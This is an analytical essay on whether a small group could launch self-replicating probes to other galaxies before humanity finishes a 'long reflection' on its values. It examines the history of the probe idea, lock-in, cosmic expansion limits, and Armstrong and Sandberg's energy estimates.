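# Self-replicating space probes launched before humanity has agreed on its values

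## Self-replicating probes and the idea of reflecting before settling space

A self-replicating probe is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends the copies on. Nobody has built one, but engineers have had rough designs since 1980. In principle, a group could spread its purposes to a great many stars by paying for only the first few probes. That possibility is relevant to a proposal from moral philosophy that humanity should spend a long period, perhaps centuries, working out what it values before it settles space.

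Suppose nearly every government accepts the proposal, and almost everyone with the means to leave promises to wait while humanity slowly debates its values. Then one group, which might be a state, a company or a sect, launches anyway. By the time the rest of humanity reaches a conclusion, the group's probes are light years away and moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. The launch might be only an expensive nuisance, or it might decide what happens in most of the universe that anyone from Earth can ever reach.

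### Where the idea of the probe came from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. A machine carrying a full plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this by having the machine use its instructions twice. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest version, a pattern on a grid made up of a box of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the coded instructions. The box follows the instructions to build a second box with no tail, then copies the tail unchanged and attaches the copy to the new box.

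In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied his ideas about self-replication to spacecraft. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first proposal for self-replicating spacecraft in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib was already asking what would happen if the machines started to mutate.

Robert Freitas made the first engineering estimate. He took Daedalus, a fusion-powered flyby craft designed by members of the British Interplanetary Society, and enlarged it so that it could stop at its destination. Its mass with fuel was 10.7 million tonnes. It would cruise at 12% of the speed of light and reach Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours, in about fifty years. There a 443-tonne package would land on a moon of a giant planet and grow into a factory that would build one new probe every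 500 years. The design assumed manufacturing in space about ten times better than that of 1980. The replicator is the self-copying payload that has to arrive, and the probe is everything launched. They need separate names because the replicator in this design is about one part in 24,000 of the launch mass, and nearly all the rest is fuel.

The physicist Frank Tipler used the idea to argue that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy. A civilisation need build only enough probes to ensure that one copies itself in another system, and the copies can then reach the remaining stars at no further cost to it. Tipler thought probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), while the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Since we see no probes, he inferred that nobody else exists in the galaxy to send them. In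 a reply to critics, printed in *Physics Today* in 1982 among readers' letters headed *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Tipler estimated that a slow probe, travelling between stars at 30 kilometres a second, would cost 3 to 30 billion dollars.

Later estimates are mostly more extreme. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) estimates that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light would fill the galaxy in about a million years, and calculates that if every probe makes two copies, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes. That calculation doesn't account for the distance the probes must travel. With the hops of about ten light years that Ellery assumes, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would take about ten thousand generations. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) extends the argument beyond the galaxy, using a model in which probes spreading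 at a tenth of the speed of light would by now have spread through half the universe if more than roughly one galaxy in a million had ever produced them.

In the best-known reply to Tipler, the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no sensible species would build such a probe. If the probes multiplied exponentially, the descendants of a single one could convert the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of themselves within two million years, a figure that *Cosmological thinking* (2010) repeats, and any species clever enough to build the first would foresee this. The argument depends heavily on the replication rate, and Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman chose a much higher one than Tipler had. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had already made a milder version of the objection in the *Physics Today* letters,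 where he expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light years.

Tipler had accepted that mutation was a danger but thought engineers could design probes so that a faulty copy would fail to start. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, supports this view by comparing probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion acts of copying. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. The comparison is loose, because a tumour dies with its host and a runaway probe has no host.

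Neither side discussed a split within the species. Sagan and Newman's prudent civilisation and Tipler's curious one each make a single decision. Wiley lists three ways a cancerous probe might arise, but immediately sets aside one of them, deliberate release by a malevolent builder, saying that nobody in the debate had it in mind. The launch described above resembles that case, though the launchers need not be malevolent and their probes may work exactly as intended.

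Tipler's defenders usually answer any explanation based on restraint by arguing that every civilisation would have to show it. Kipping cites the name that the astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues gave the mistake of assuming this, the "monocultural fallacy". The same argument applies within one species, where a single defector is enough to launch probes. The physicist S. Jay Olson has since asked which members of a civilisation would be most likely to do so. One large difference is that groups living around the same star can at least try to police one another, while civilisations thousands of light years apart cannot.

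### The long reflection

Such a launch would cut short a period of reflection proposed mainly by two philosophers. One of them, Toby Ord, sets out a three-stage strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity should first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It should then take the time to work out which kind of future is best, which Ord calls the long reflection. It should set about achieving its potential only after that. Ord gives moral philosophy a central part in the second stage but expects it to draw on many other disciplines. He doesn't think people need a complete answer before they act, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at before each irreversible step.

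In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill describes the long reflection as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what the best society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. He doubts that anything quite like it will happen, but treats it as an ideal to approximate.

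MacAskill also finds the idea awkward because a society may have to protect certain institutions from change in order to keep the question of values open. The problem is acute for space, because if anyone is free to launch probes, the period of reflection ends as soon as one group loses patience and does so.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

Writers on these subjects usually describe what goes wrong in such a case as lock-in. The definition that MacAskill regards as the best available comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's "AGI and Lock-in" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, quotes it. A feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a certain time if two things are true:

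- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman single out global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values outside that set.

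An event can influence the far future even if the world keeps changing afterwards. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant power once very capable AI exists. The winner's form of government might change repeatedly over the following centuries, but the outcome of the contest could still affect what we should expect of the far future.

MacAskill nevertheless prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the most worrying cases the people in charge could change course at any time and never do. Defining lock-in as any state that persists with high probability doesn't help much, because the definition then depends on how loosely one reads "persists". There is also no sharp line between "notable" uncertainty and the ordinary kind, so lock-in amounts to a large degree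 of predictable path-dependence. MacAskill instead looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and that predictably change the expected value of the future.

An early launch clearly passes the contingency test, since a handful of people could decide either way. It is much harder to say whether its effects would last and take a predictable direction.

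### Why there is a limit to what anyone can reach

Probes can reach only a finite number of galaxies because space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the distances to other galaxies are growing at an increasing rate, so a probe sent to one of them would have a destination that recedes as it travels.

Kipping gives the basic equation. Imagine a map of the universe that stretches along with it, so that galaxies stay at fixed points on the paper. A front of probes moving at speed *u* covers the map at the rate

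d*χ*/d*t* = *u* / *a*(*t*),

where *χ* is distance on the map and *a* is the scale factor, the size of the universe relative to today. As *a* grows, a year of travel covers less and less of the map. Kipping uses this to work out how far probes could have come by now, but it applies equally to the future. Cosmologists expect *a* to go on doubling roughly every twelve billion years. During the first doubling a beam of light crosses a certain stretch of map, during the second about half as much, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total creeps towards twice the first stretch and never passes it.

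Light leaving Earth today will never reach anything that is now more than 16 to 17 billion light years away. The region within that distance is the reachable universe. Astronomers can see galaxies beyond it by light that set out long ago, but nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

A front of probes that maintains half the speed of light reaches half as far as light could, and so covers an eighth of the volume. To maintain that speed, probes must stop to build and launch new ones, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes. All of this matters only if probes can cross between galaxies, and Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that they could. The reachable region also shrinks with time, as galaxies near its edge slip out of range for good. A group impatient to leave can cite this loss as a reason not to wait.

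### Three claims about a launch

People who worry about early launches tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: that nobody can undo the launch, that it determines who gets the resources, and that it determines which values prevail.

We can learn little about the stakes of launching a probe from irreversibility alone. Nobody can undo the 1977 launch of Voyager 1, but the probe settled no part of space because it cannot build anything or hold territory. Whether a launch can be reversed is a question of physics and engineering. It depends on whether a signal or a faster craft could catch the probe and whether the probe would respond to commands.

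MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to take, then whoever has them at the start could keep them indefinitely. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement would stay the most powerful. This argument depends heavily on defence-dominance, and MacAskill concedes that past periods of it, such as the age of castles, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack. The early launcher must also arrive first, with machinery that works. A probe launched in 2100 might break down or be overtaken by a better one launched in 2150.

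Even secure possession of resources in space would not settle which values guide their use. Owners can change their minds, give systems away or trade them. They can also send machines that carry no final purpose. In MacAskill's sketch of settlement, the spacecraft build an industrial base and then a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. A group could therefore claim a million galaxies and let the people still deliberating at home decide how to use them. This would be unusual behavior for a defector, but it shows that taking the resources and fixing the values are separate acts. Values can also become fixed without any launch, for instance if a single world government on Earth makes itself permanent.

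### What would have to be true

A launch pre-empts humanity's deliberation if, by the time humanity reaches a conclusion, that conclusion no longer makes much difference to what happens in most of the reachable universe. This requires several conditions to all hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If eight independent conditions each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold would be about 17%.

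These conditions are not independent, and they do not all pull the same way. Cheap, fast probes would put a launch within the means of more groups, but they would also help everyone else to send something faster afterwards. For an early launch to pre-empt the deliberation, the answer to every one of these questions has to be yes:

1. Can anyone gather the energy and machinery to send replicators to other galaxies, and not just to a few nearby stars?
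2. Could a small group do it, with probes that still work on arrival?
3. Could the group get its probes away before others noticed and stopped it?
4. Once the probes have gone, are they beyond recall and deaf to new instructions?
5. Would they keep their lead over later, faster probes, and hold what they had taken?
6. Would the values sent with them survive the journey, the copying and whatever grows at the far end?
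7. Would a group able to launch want to go early, given what waiting costs?
8. Would the rules and countermeasures that the rest of humanity had prepared fail to prevent it?

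## The energy and machinery needed to reach other galaxies

The best-known estimate of what a launch to other galaxies would take is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg sketched a probe, counted the galaxies it could reach and added up the energy needed to send one to each. The total was about as much energy as a swarm of mirrors around the Sun could supply in six hours.

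In the Oxford University press release *Silence in the sky*, Stuart Armstrong describes the paper as both a study of humanity's future and a way of making the Fermi paradox worse. The paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere, yet we see no sign of it. It gets worse because, if humans could travel between galaxies, so could any intelligent life in the millions of galaxies close enough for it to have reached us by now.

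For that purpose, Armstrong and Sandberg needed to show only that one design breaks no known law of physics and that a civilisation that controls its star's energy output could build it. They assume that the whole human race wants to do it. In the abstract of the published version, they call the project relatively simple for a "star-spanning" civilisation. They did not estimate what a small group could manage, although people worried about early launches sometimes cite the six-hour figure as if they had.

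### Two assumptions and a 30-gram machine

The calculation assumes that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within the next few millennia, perhaps in the form of reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains. The calculation also assumes that people can automate any task they can perform, including building factories. If both assumptions hold, the size of a project is not much of an obstacle, because machines that can build more machines need only energy, material and time.

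Their estimate of the replicator's mass is also based on living things. The bacterium *E. coli*, which can copy itself, has a mass of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. The smallest acorns have a mass of about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered device that builds a very large factory for making acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would have a harder task than an acorn in soil, because it would have to move about, unfold its own solar collectors and extract materials from rock. Its instructions would add little mass, because DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram and a few grams would hold any plausible set of blueprints. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the manipulator arms.

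The 30-gram figure is a judgement that doesn't follow directly from the examples. One natural organism grows from a gram and others survive in harsh places, but none has built a launch site from a bare asteroid. Whether engineers could build such a replicator at all is a separate dispute. Armstrong and Sandberg use 500 tonnes as an upper limit, roughly the mass of the landing package in Freitas's 1980 design. That is about 17 million times the 30-gram figure, and nearly every resource requirement in the calculation rises in proportion.

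### Stopping at the other end

A launcher at home can supply all the speed, so the probe needs fuel only for braking. Fuel has mass, though, and the rocket must also slow the fuel that it has not yet burned. The relativistic rocket equation, rearranged to give the starting mass, is

*m*₀ = *m*₁ exp[ (*c* / *I*) artanh(Δ*v* / *c*) ],

where *m*₁ is the mass that arrives, Δ*v* is the speed to be lost and *I* is the specific impulse, here expressed as an effective exhaust speed. If a fraction *η* of the fuel's mass turns into energy, then *I*/*c* = √(2*η* − *η*²). After allowing for a rocket that is 5% machinery, Armstrong and Sandberg get exhaust speeds of 0.04c for nuclear fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter.

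The mass a rocket needs in order to stop depends exponentially on its exhaust speed, so the choice of fuel makes a large difference. To stop from 0.5c, a fission rocket has to start out about a million times as heavy as its payload, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams. Fusion can stop the same payload from 0.8c with 13.6 tonnes, and antimatter can stop it from 0.99c with 3.2 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg round these up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms. Fission is impractical at the highest of these speeds, because a fission rocket able to stop 30 grams from 0.99c would outweigh Jupiter.

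They also consider a 1-kilogram probe with no braking rocket, launched at 0.99c towards the most distant galaxies. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe, so on a long enough journey it arrives with much of its speed gone.

Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the fission rocket may be the least conservative part of the design. They assume it extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available, whereas current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the same equation gives a starting mass of about 3,400 tonnes, more than a hundred times the original figure. The forum note *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* credits Oliver Habryka with spotting the problem, and says attainable specific impulse could determine whether space colonisation is affordable at all.

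The fuel would also have to last the journey. The fusion reaction in the calculation burns tritium, half of which decays every twelve years, so the probe would have to make its tritium just before arrival. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, but a probe at 0.5c would take two billion years to travel a billion light years, and only about a seventh of its uranium-235 would be left. A chain reaction also needs roughly a kilogram of uranium-235, even with good moderators and reflectors, and the rocket would still be moving at about 0.14c when it had burned down to one kilogram.

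These objections would be fatal if rockets were the only way to stop, but a probe might instead use a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that pushes against the thin gas in and around the target galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg left this out to stay conservative. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a speculative essay by a self-described non-physicist, relies on it for most of the braking. In that design, superconducting coils create a magnetic bubble kilometres to tens of kilometres across, which slows the probe over hundreds or thousands of light years. The sail becomes less effective at lower speeds, so a small engine does the remaining braking. If this works, the probe avoids the million-to-one ratio of fuel to payload and depends much less on exhaust speed.

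### Dust, and how many probes to send

At 0.99c, a speck of dust can hit a probe with as much energy as a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe that can survive such a blast, about 800 kilojoules, and repair lesser damage. A grain carrying that much energy at that speed would have a mass of about 1.5 billionths of a gram and be roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across.

If dangerous grains are scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them falls exponentially with distance. The number of probes one must launch to expect one survivor is therefore

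*R* = exp(*dAρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area of the probe's front and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg use a front of one square centimetre, with the rocket packed up behind it, and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ grains per cubic centimetre. For the farthest galaxies they get *R* = 30.7 and round it up to 40 probes per galaxy. At 0.8c and 0.5c, where only larger and rarer grains are dangerous, two probes are enough.

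The March 2013 preprint, which contains the full calculation, mistakenly gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs instead of 4.09 gigaparsecs, or about 13 billion light years. With megaparsecs, the exponent would be about 0.004, and a single probe per galaxy would almost always get through.

Forty probes per galaxy is probably more than necessary if the dust estimate is right, because most target galaxies are closer than the farthest ones, the probes slow down on the way, and the expansion of the universe thins the dust while they travel. But Armstrong and Sandberg list the dust estimate and rocket efficiency as the two most vulnerable inputs. They warn that ten times as much large-grained dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to our own. Their formula gives a less severe limit. The farthest galaxies would then need about 10¹⁵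 probes each, which is impractical, but a galaxy 300 million light years away would need only two or three.

The probe's frontal area matters just as much, since *A* is in the exponent too. An unshielded probe with a frontal area of one square metre, no tougher than the small one, would have almost no chance of reaching even the nearest large cluster of galaxies. Larger probes must carry shields. For a payload of one tonne, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other systems, including lasers to ionise dust ahead of the craft and a magnetic field to deflect it. Even with this protection, the essay's plan involves sending 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy.

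### Taking Mercury apart

The power would come from a Dyson swarm, which is a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half of Mercury's mass would cover a sphere the size of its orbit with 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre. That is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, far more than a mirror requires.

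The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where other machines make it into more collectors, which beam power back to Mercury for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight striking a collector ends up as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, at nine megajoules a kilogram;
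- half the material is good enough for collectors;
- turning rock into a working collector in orbit takes five years.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collector yields about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms of material off the planet each second, or some 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material makes about 670 square kilometres of new collector, so each five-year cycle multiplies the area by roughly 670. Starting from one square kilometre, six cycles would exceed the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres needed for the complete swarm. These 30 years are close to the 31 years and 85 days in Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, in which most of the planet is dismantled in the last four years. Starting with a thousand times as many panels would save only about one cycle.

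Heat is the weak point in Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable for dismantling Mercury. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and doing most of this in four years means lifting rock at an average power of more than 10²² watts. If only a tenth of the power supplied went into lifting and the rest ended up as heat on the planet, the surface would have to be about twice as hot as the Sun's to radiate it away. Keeping the surface near 1,500 kelvin, roughly where rock melts, would stretch the job to more than 20,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the cooling of the core as a worry but don't include a limit on heat in their timetable.

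The builders could get around this problem by doing most of the processing in orbit. They could also make the collectors far thinner than half a millimetre, so that they needed only a small part of the planet, or use an incomplete swarm and spend longer on the launch. The figure of 31 years is best read as the time exponential growth would take if nothing overheated.

A finished swarm would need constant steering to avoid collisions. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates that if nobody steers a full swarm with random orbits, the average collector at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star is hit after about two months, and the fragments of the first collisions can destroy the rest within days. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) finds that sorting the collectors into belts doesn't help once there is some disorder, because they collide at lower speeds but are more crowded. Armstrong and Sandberg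 knew that the collectors would need coordinating but did not think it a major difficulty. They may be right if the launch takes hours, but a launch that takes centuries would need a society, or a very reliable control system, that lasts as long.

### Launching to every galaxy directly

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, a single site launches probes directly to every reachable galaxy. In older accounts of expansion, settlers travel to the nearest star, build up an industry there, and then move on to the next. The number of destinations served directly from one site is its fan-out, which in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario ranges from a hundred million to several billion. A longer trip through intergalactic space takes hardly any more energy than a short one, because the probe coasts nearly all the way. Stopping at intermediate galaxies would waste time while the more distant ones recede.

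When a replicator arrives in a new galaxy, it dismantles a planet, builds a swarm and sends probes to the galaxy's stars in the same way. The probes would reach nearly every star within two or three generations of copying, whereas spreading across the Milky Way alone in short hops would take about ten thousand.

Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching directly from the Sun might not work, because the Milky Way is much dustier than the space outside it. They suggest staging posts a few kiloparsecs outside the galaxy, which they say would add little time on a cosmic scale. Three kiloparsecs is about 10,000 light years, which would take 20,000 years to cross at 0.5c. That is tiny compared with the age of the universe but much longer than the centuries of reflection that MacAskill has in mind. A group hoping to decide the future of distant galaxies before everyone else had finished thinking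 would therefore much prefer to launch directly from the solar system, perhaps accepting heavy losses or using lasers to clear a path through the dust, as *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests.

The number of galaxies a probe can reach depends on its speed. A probe launched at 0.5c that then coasts can travel about 4 billion light years in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of the universe. This is half the range of a craft that maintains 0.5c, which the figures in Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) imply is about 8 billion light years. A coasting probe can reach 7.6 billion light years if launched at 0.8c, and about 13 billion if launched at 0.99c.

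A single wave of coasting probes covers less than 2% of the reachable universe by volume at 0.5c, about a tenth at 0.8c, and more than half at 0.99c. Replicators could extend the slower waves by building new launchers where they land, but they would first need time to set up an industry there. A group that wanted to claim most of the reachable universe with a single wave would need probes that travel at close to 0.99c.

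The galaxy counts are rough. Armstrong and Sandberg took their density from Gott and colleagues' *A Map of the Universe* (2005), which puts the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe at about 170 billion. Ord includes fainter galaxies and estimates that light could reach 20 billion. At Ord's density, Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 4.13 billion galaxies within range at 0.99c would rise to about 9 billion.

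### Where the six hours come from

The table combines the parts. Probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator, and the total energy is what the probes must carry at launch, not counting any losses in the swarm or the launcher.

| Braking | Launch speed | Probe mass | Galaxies reached | Probes sent | Total energy (joules) | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
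| Fission | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 231 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 1.37 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion row, which requires the most energy. A 15-tonne probe at 0.8c has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so 1.52 billion of them have 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm turns a third of this into useful power and the launcher passes on half of that, so a sixth of the Sun's output, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, reaches the probes. At that power, the launch takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Without any losses, it would take one hour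 of the Sun's output.

The preprint's energy table has another error, in the row for probes without rockets. It lists the kinetic energy of a 1-kilogram probe at 0.99c as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, ten times the correct figure of 5.47 × 10¹⁷, which is a fifth of the energy of the 5-kilogram probe at the same speed. The error doesn't affect the totals, which Armstrong and Sandberg evidently calculated from the correct figure.

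The antimatter row is optimistic for a different reason. It counts only the energy contained in the fuel, and the later allowance for losses assumes that the antimatter factory wastes only half its power, whereas today's accelerators waste nearly all of theirs.

The six-hour figure is the energy needed for the launch, expressed as the time the Sun takes to emit it. Launching every probe within six hours would mean firing 70,000 a second. The launcher would also be enormous. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest coilguns, which use magnetic fields to accelerate the probe along a track, or lasers and particle beams that push it from behind, but they don't specify a size. A track a hundred times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at about 400 times Earth's gravity to reach 0.8c, and each run would take more than a day. A civilisation would presumably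 build many tracks and spread the launches over years. Over one year, the fusion launch would use less than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

### What happens when the inputs change

Replicator mass affects launch time more than anything else. Replacing 30 grams with 500 tonnes multiplies every launch time by about 17 million, turning half an hour into 938 years and six hours into 11,400 years. Times this long would matter for a launch meant to get ahead of a debate lasting a few centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg call them insignificant on a cosmic scale, which is true for a civilisation with no deadline.

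Even these longer times are based only on the energy required. A fission-braked probe carrying a 500-tonne replicator would have a mass of about 580 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it uranium-235, and the full set of probes would need more than 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium-235. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium of all kinds, less than 1/40,000 of the amount needed. The full set of probes therefore could not use fission braking with the heavy replicator, however much power was available.

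The one-tonne payload in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* lies between the extremes, and its magnetic sail lets the probe stop without rocket fuel. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes at 0.9c takes nearly 6 × 10³³ joules, over 4,000 times as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion launch. With the same losses, the launch would use about three years of the Sun's whole output. The essay proposes spreading this over a few thousand years at 0.1% of that output. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could therefore still launch payloads more than 30,000 times heavier than 30 grams, provided the probes can stop without rockets.

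How far the probes can travel depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that its density never changes, as does Ord. That assumption now looks less secure. According to *Looking beyond lambda* (2025), results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey, suggest at face value that dark energy has been changing. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) reports that the combined data differ from constant dark energy by 3.8 standard deviations, less than the five physicists usually require before announcing a discovery.

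Ord explains that the future of the expansion depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density is constant. If *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion continues to accelerate and only a finite number of galaxies are in range, much as in the standard picture. If it stays above −1/3, there is no such limit, and no launch from Earth could ever claim most of the reachable galaxies. If it stays below −1, the expansion would eventually tear galaxies apart. The survey's results put *w* somewhat above −1 today but also suggest that it is changing, so we cannot yet tell which of these futures to expect.

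Even with these changes, sending probes to every reachable galaxy would require power on the scale of a star. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes a more modest programme, in which 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars and launched into orbit around it, would supply 18.35 terawatts within fifty years of the start of construction. That equals the world's power consumption in 2019. At that power, a launcher that wastes half its energy would take almost five billion years to send off the fusion-braked probes. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that aiming at clusters of galaxies, and letting the replicators spread out from there, could cut the energy by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but the launch would still take millions of years at 18 terawatts.

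## How small a group could launch, and whether the probes would work

A small group is unlikely to control the power of a star, but it could send one probe carrying a single replicator to a nearby star. The replicator would build an industry from whatever planets and asteroids it found there, and that industry would use that star's light to launch probes to other galaxies.

The group would have to wait, though, because Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.4 light years away, and a seed moving at 0.2c would take about 22 years to get there. If it found a planet like Mercury and could turn it into a Dyson swarm as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, that would take another 31 years. Probes would then leave for other galaxies about 53 years after the seed left Earth, before a debate lasting centuries had ended. The plan saves a great deal of energy, but one small machine would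 have to do work that Armstrong and Sandberg assigned to a whole civilisation.

### The energy for one seed

The world's energy supply in 2025 was a little over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 trillion watts. The kinetic energy of a fast probe of mass *m* is

*E* = (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

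At 0.2c the Lorentz factor, *γ*, is about 1.0206, so a 30-gram replicator has a kinetic energy of about 5.6 × 10¹³ joules. The world uses that much energy in three seconds. A one-gigawatt power station would take about 15 hours to produce it, and at ten cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost about 1.5 million dollars.

| What travels | Speed | Kinetic energy (joules) | World energy supply for |
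|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g replicator, no brakes | 0.2c | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 3 seconds |
| 30 g replicator with fusion rocket, 330 g in all | 0.2c | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 32 seconds |
| 30 g replicator with antimatter rocket, 5 kg in all | 0.99c | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 40 hours |
| 30 g replicator with fusion rocket, 15 t in all | 0.8c | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |
| 500 t replicator, no brakes | 0.2c | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years |

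These figures leave out most of what makes a launch hard. Without brakes, a seed at 0.2c would cross a planetary system as wide as ours in less than two days and continue into deep space. With Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds, a fusion rocket could stop 30 grams from that speed with a total mass of about 330 grams, and a fission rocket could do it with about 5 kilograms. But nobody knows how to make a fusion engine that weighs a few hundred grams, and the fission rocket would again run too low on uranium before it stopped. A magnetic sail would avoid both problems if engineers could make one light enough.

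The 5-kilogram probe needs antimatter, and the 40 hours in the table don't include making it. Armstrong and Sandberg put the energy in its fuel at 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy equivalent of the whole 5 kilograms. A perfectly efficient factory could make that much fuel with under seven hours of the world's energy supply. A factory that turned only a thousandth of its energy into fuel would need nine months of that supply, and one that turned a millionth into fuel would need about 750 years of it.

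A laser could launch the seed by bouncing light off a reflective sail, but light carries little momentum for its energy, so most of the energy stays in the reflected beam. Accelerating a seed and sail with a combined mass of 30 grams to 0.2c would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules of light, even with a perfect mirror. That is more than five times the kinetic energy they would gain. If the push lasted ten minutes, the beam would need a power of 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Batteries could store the energy beforehand, but the group would still need enough lasers to produce 500 gigawatts. At a dollar per watt, the lasers would cost 500 billion dollars, while the energy in the beam would cost about 8 million dollars.

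The seed would also have to survive an acceleration of about 10,000 times Earth's gravity. A gentler push would need less power, but the laser would have to keep its beam on the sail for longer and from farther away. A ten-minute push ends with the sail 18 million kilometres away, and one ten times as long would end at 180 million. A coilgun with the same acceleration would need a track 18 million kilometres long, nearly fifty times the distance to the Moon. A wealthy sect could probably afford the energy for a 30-gram seed, but not any of these launchers at anything like today's prices.

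### Where interstellar launchers stand

The best-known attempt to develop a laser launcher is on hold. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded programme, planned to use ground-based lasers to send craft of about a gram past Alpha Centauri at a fifth of the speed of light. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, the funding and the large meetings have stopped. Starshot's executive director, Pete Worden, told the magazine he was trying to hand parts of the work to others.

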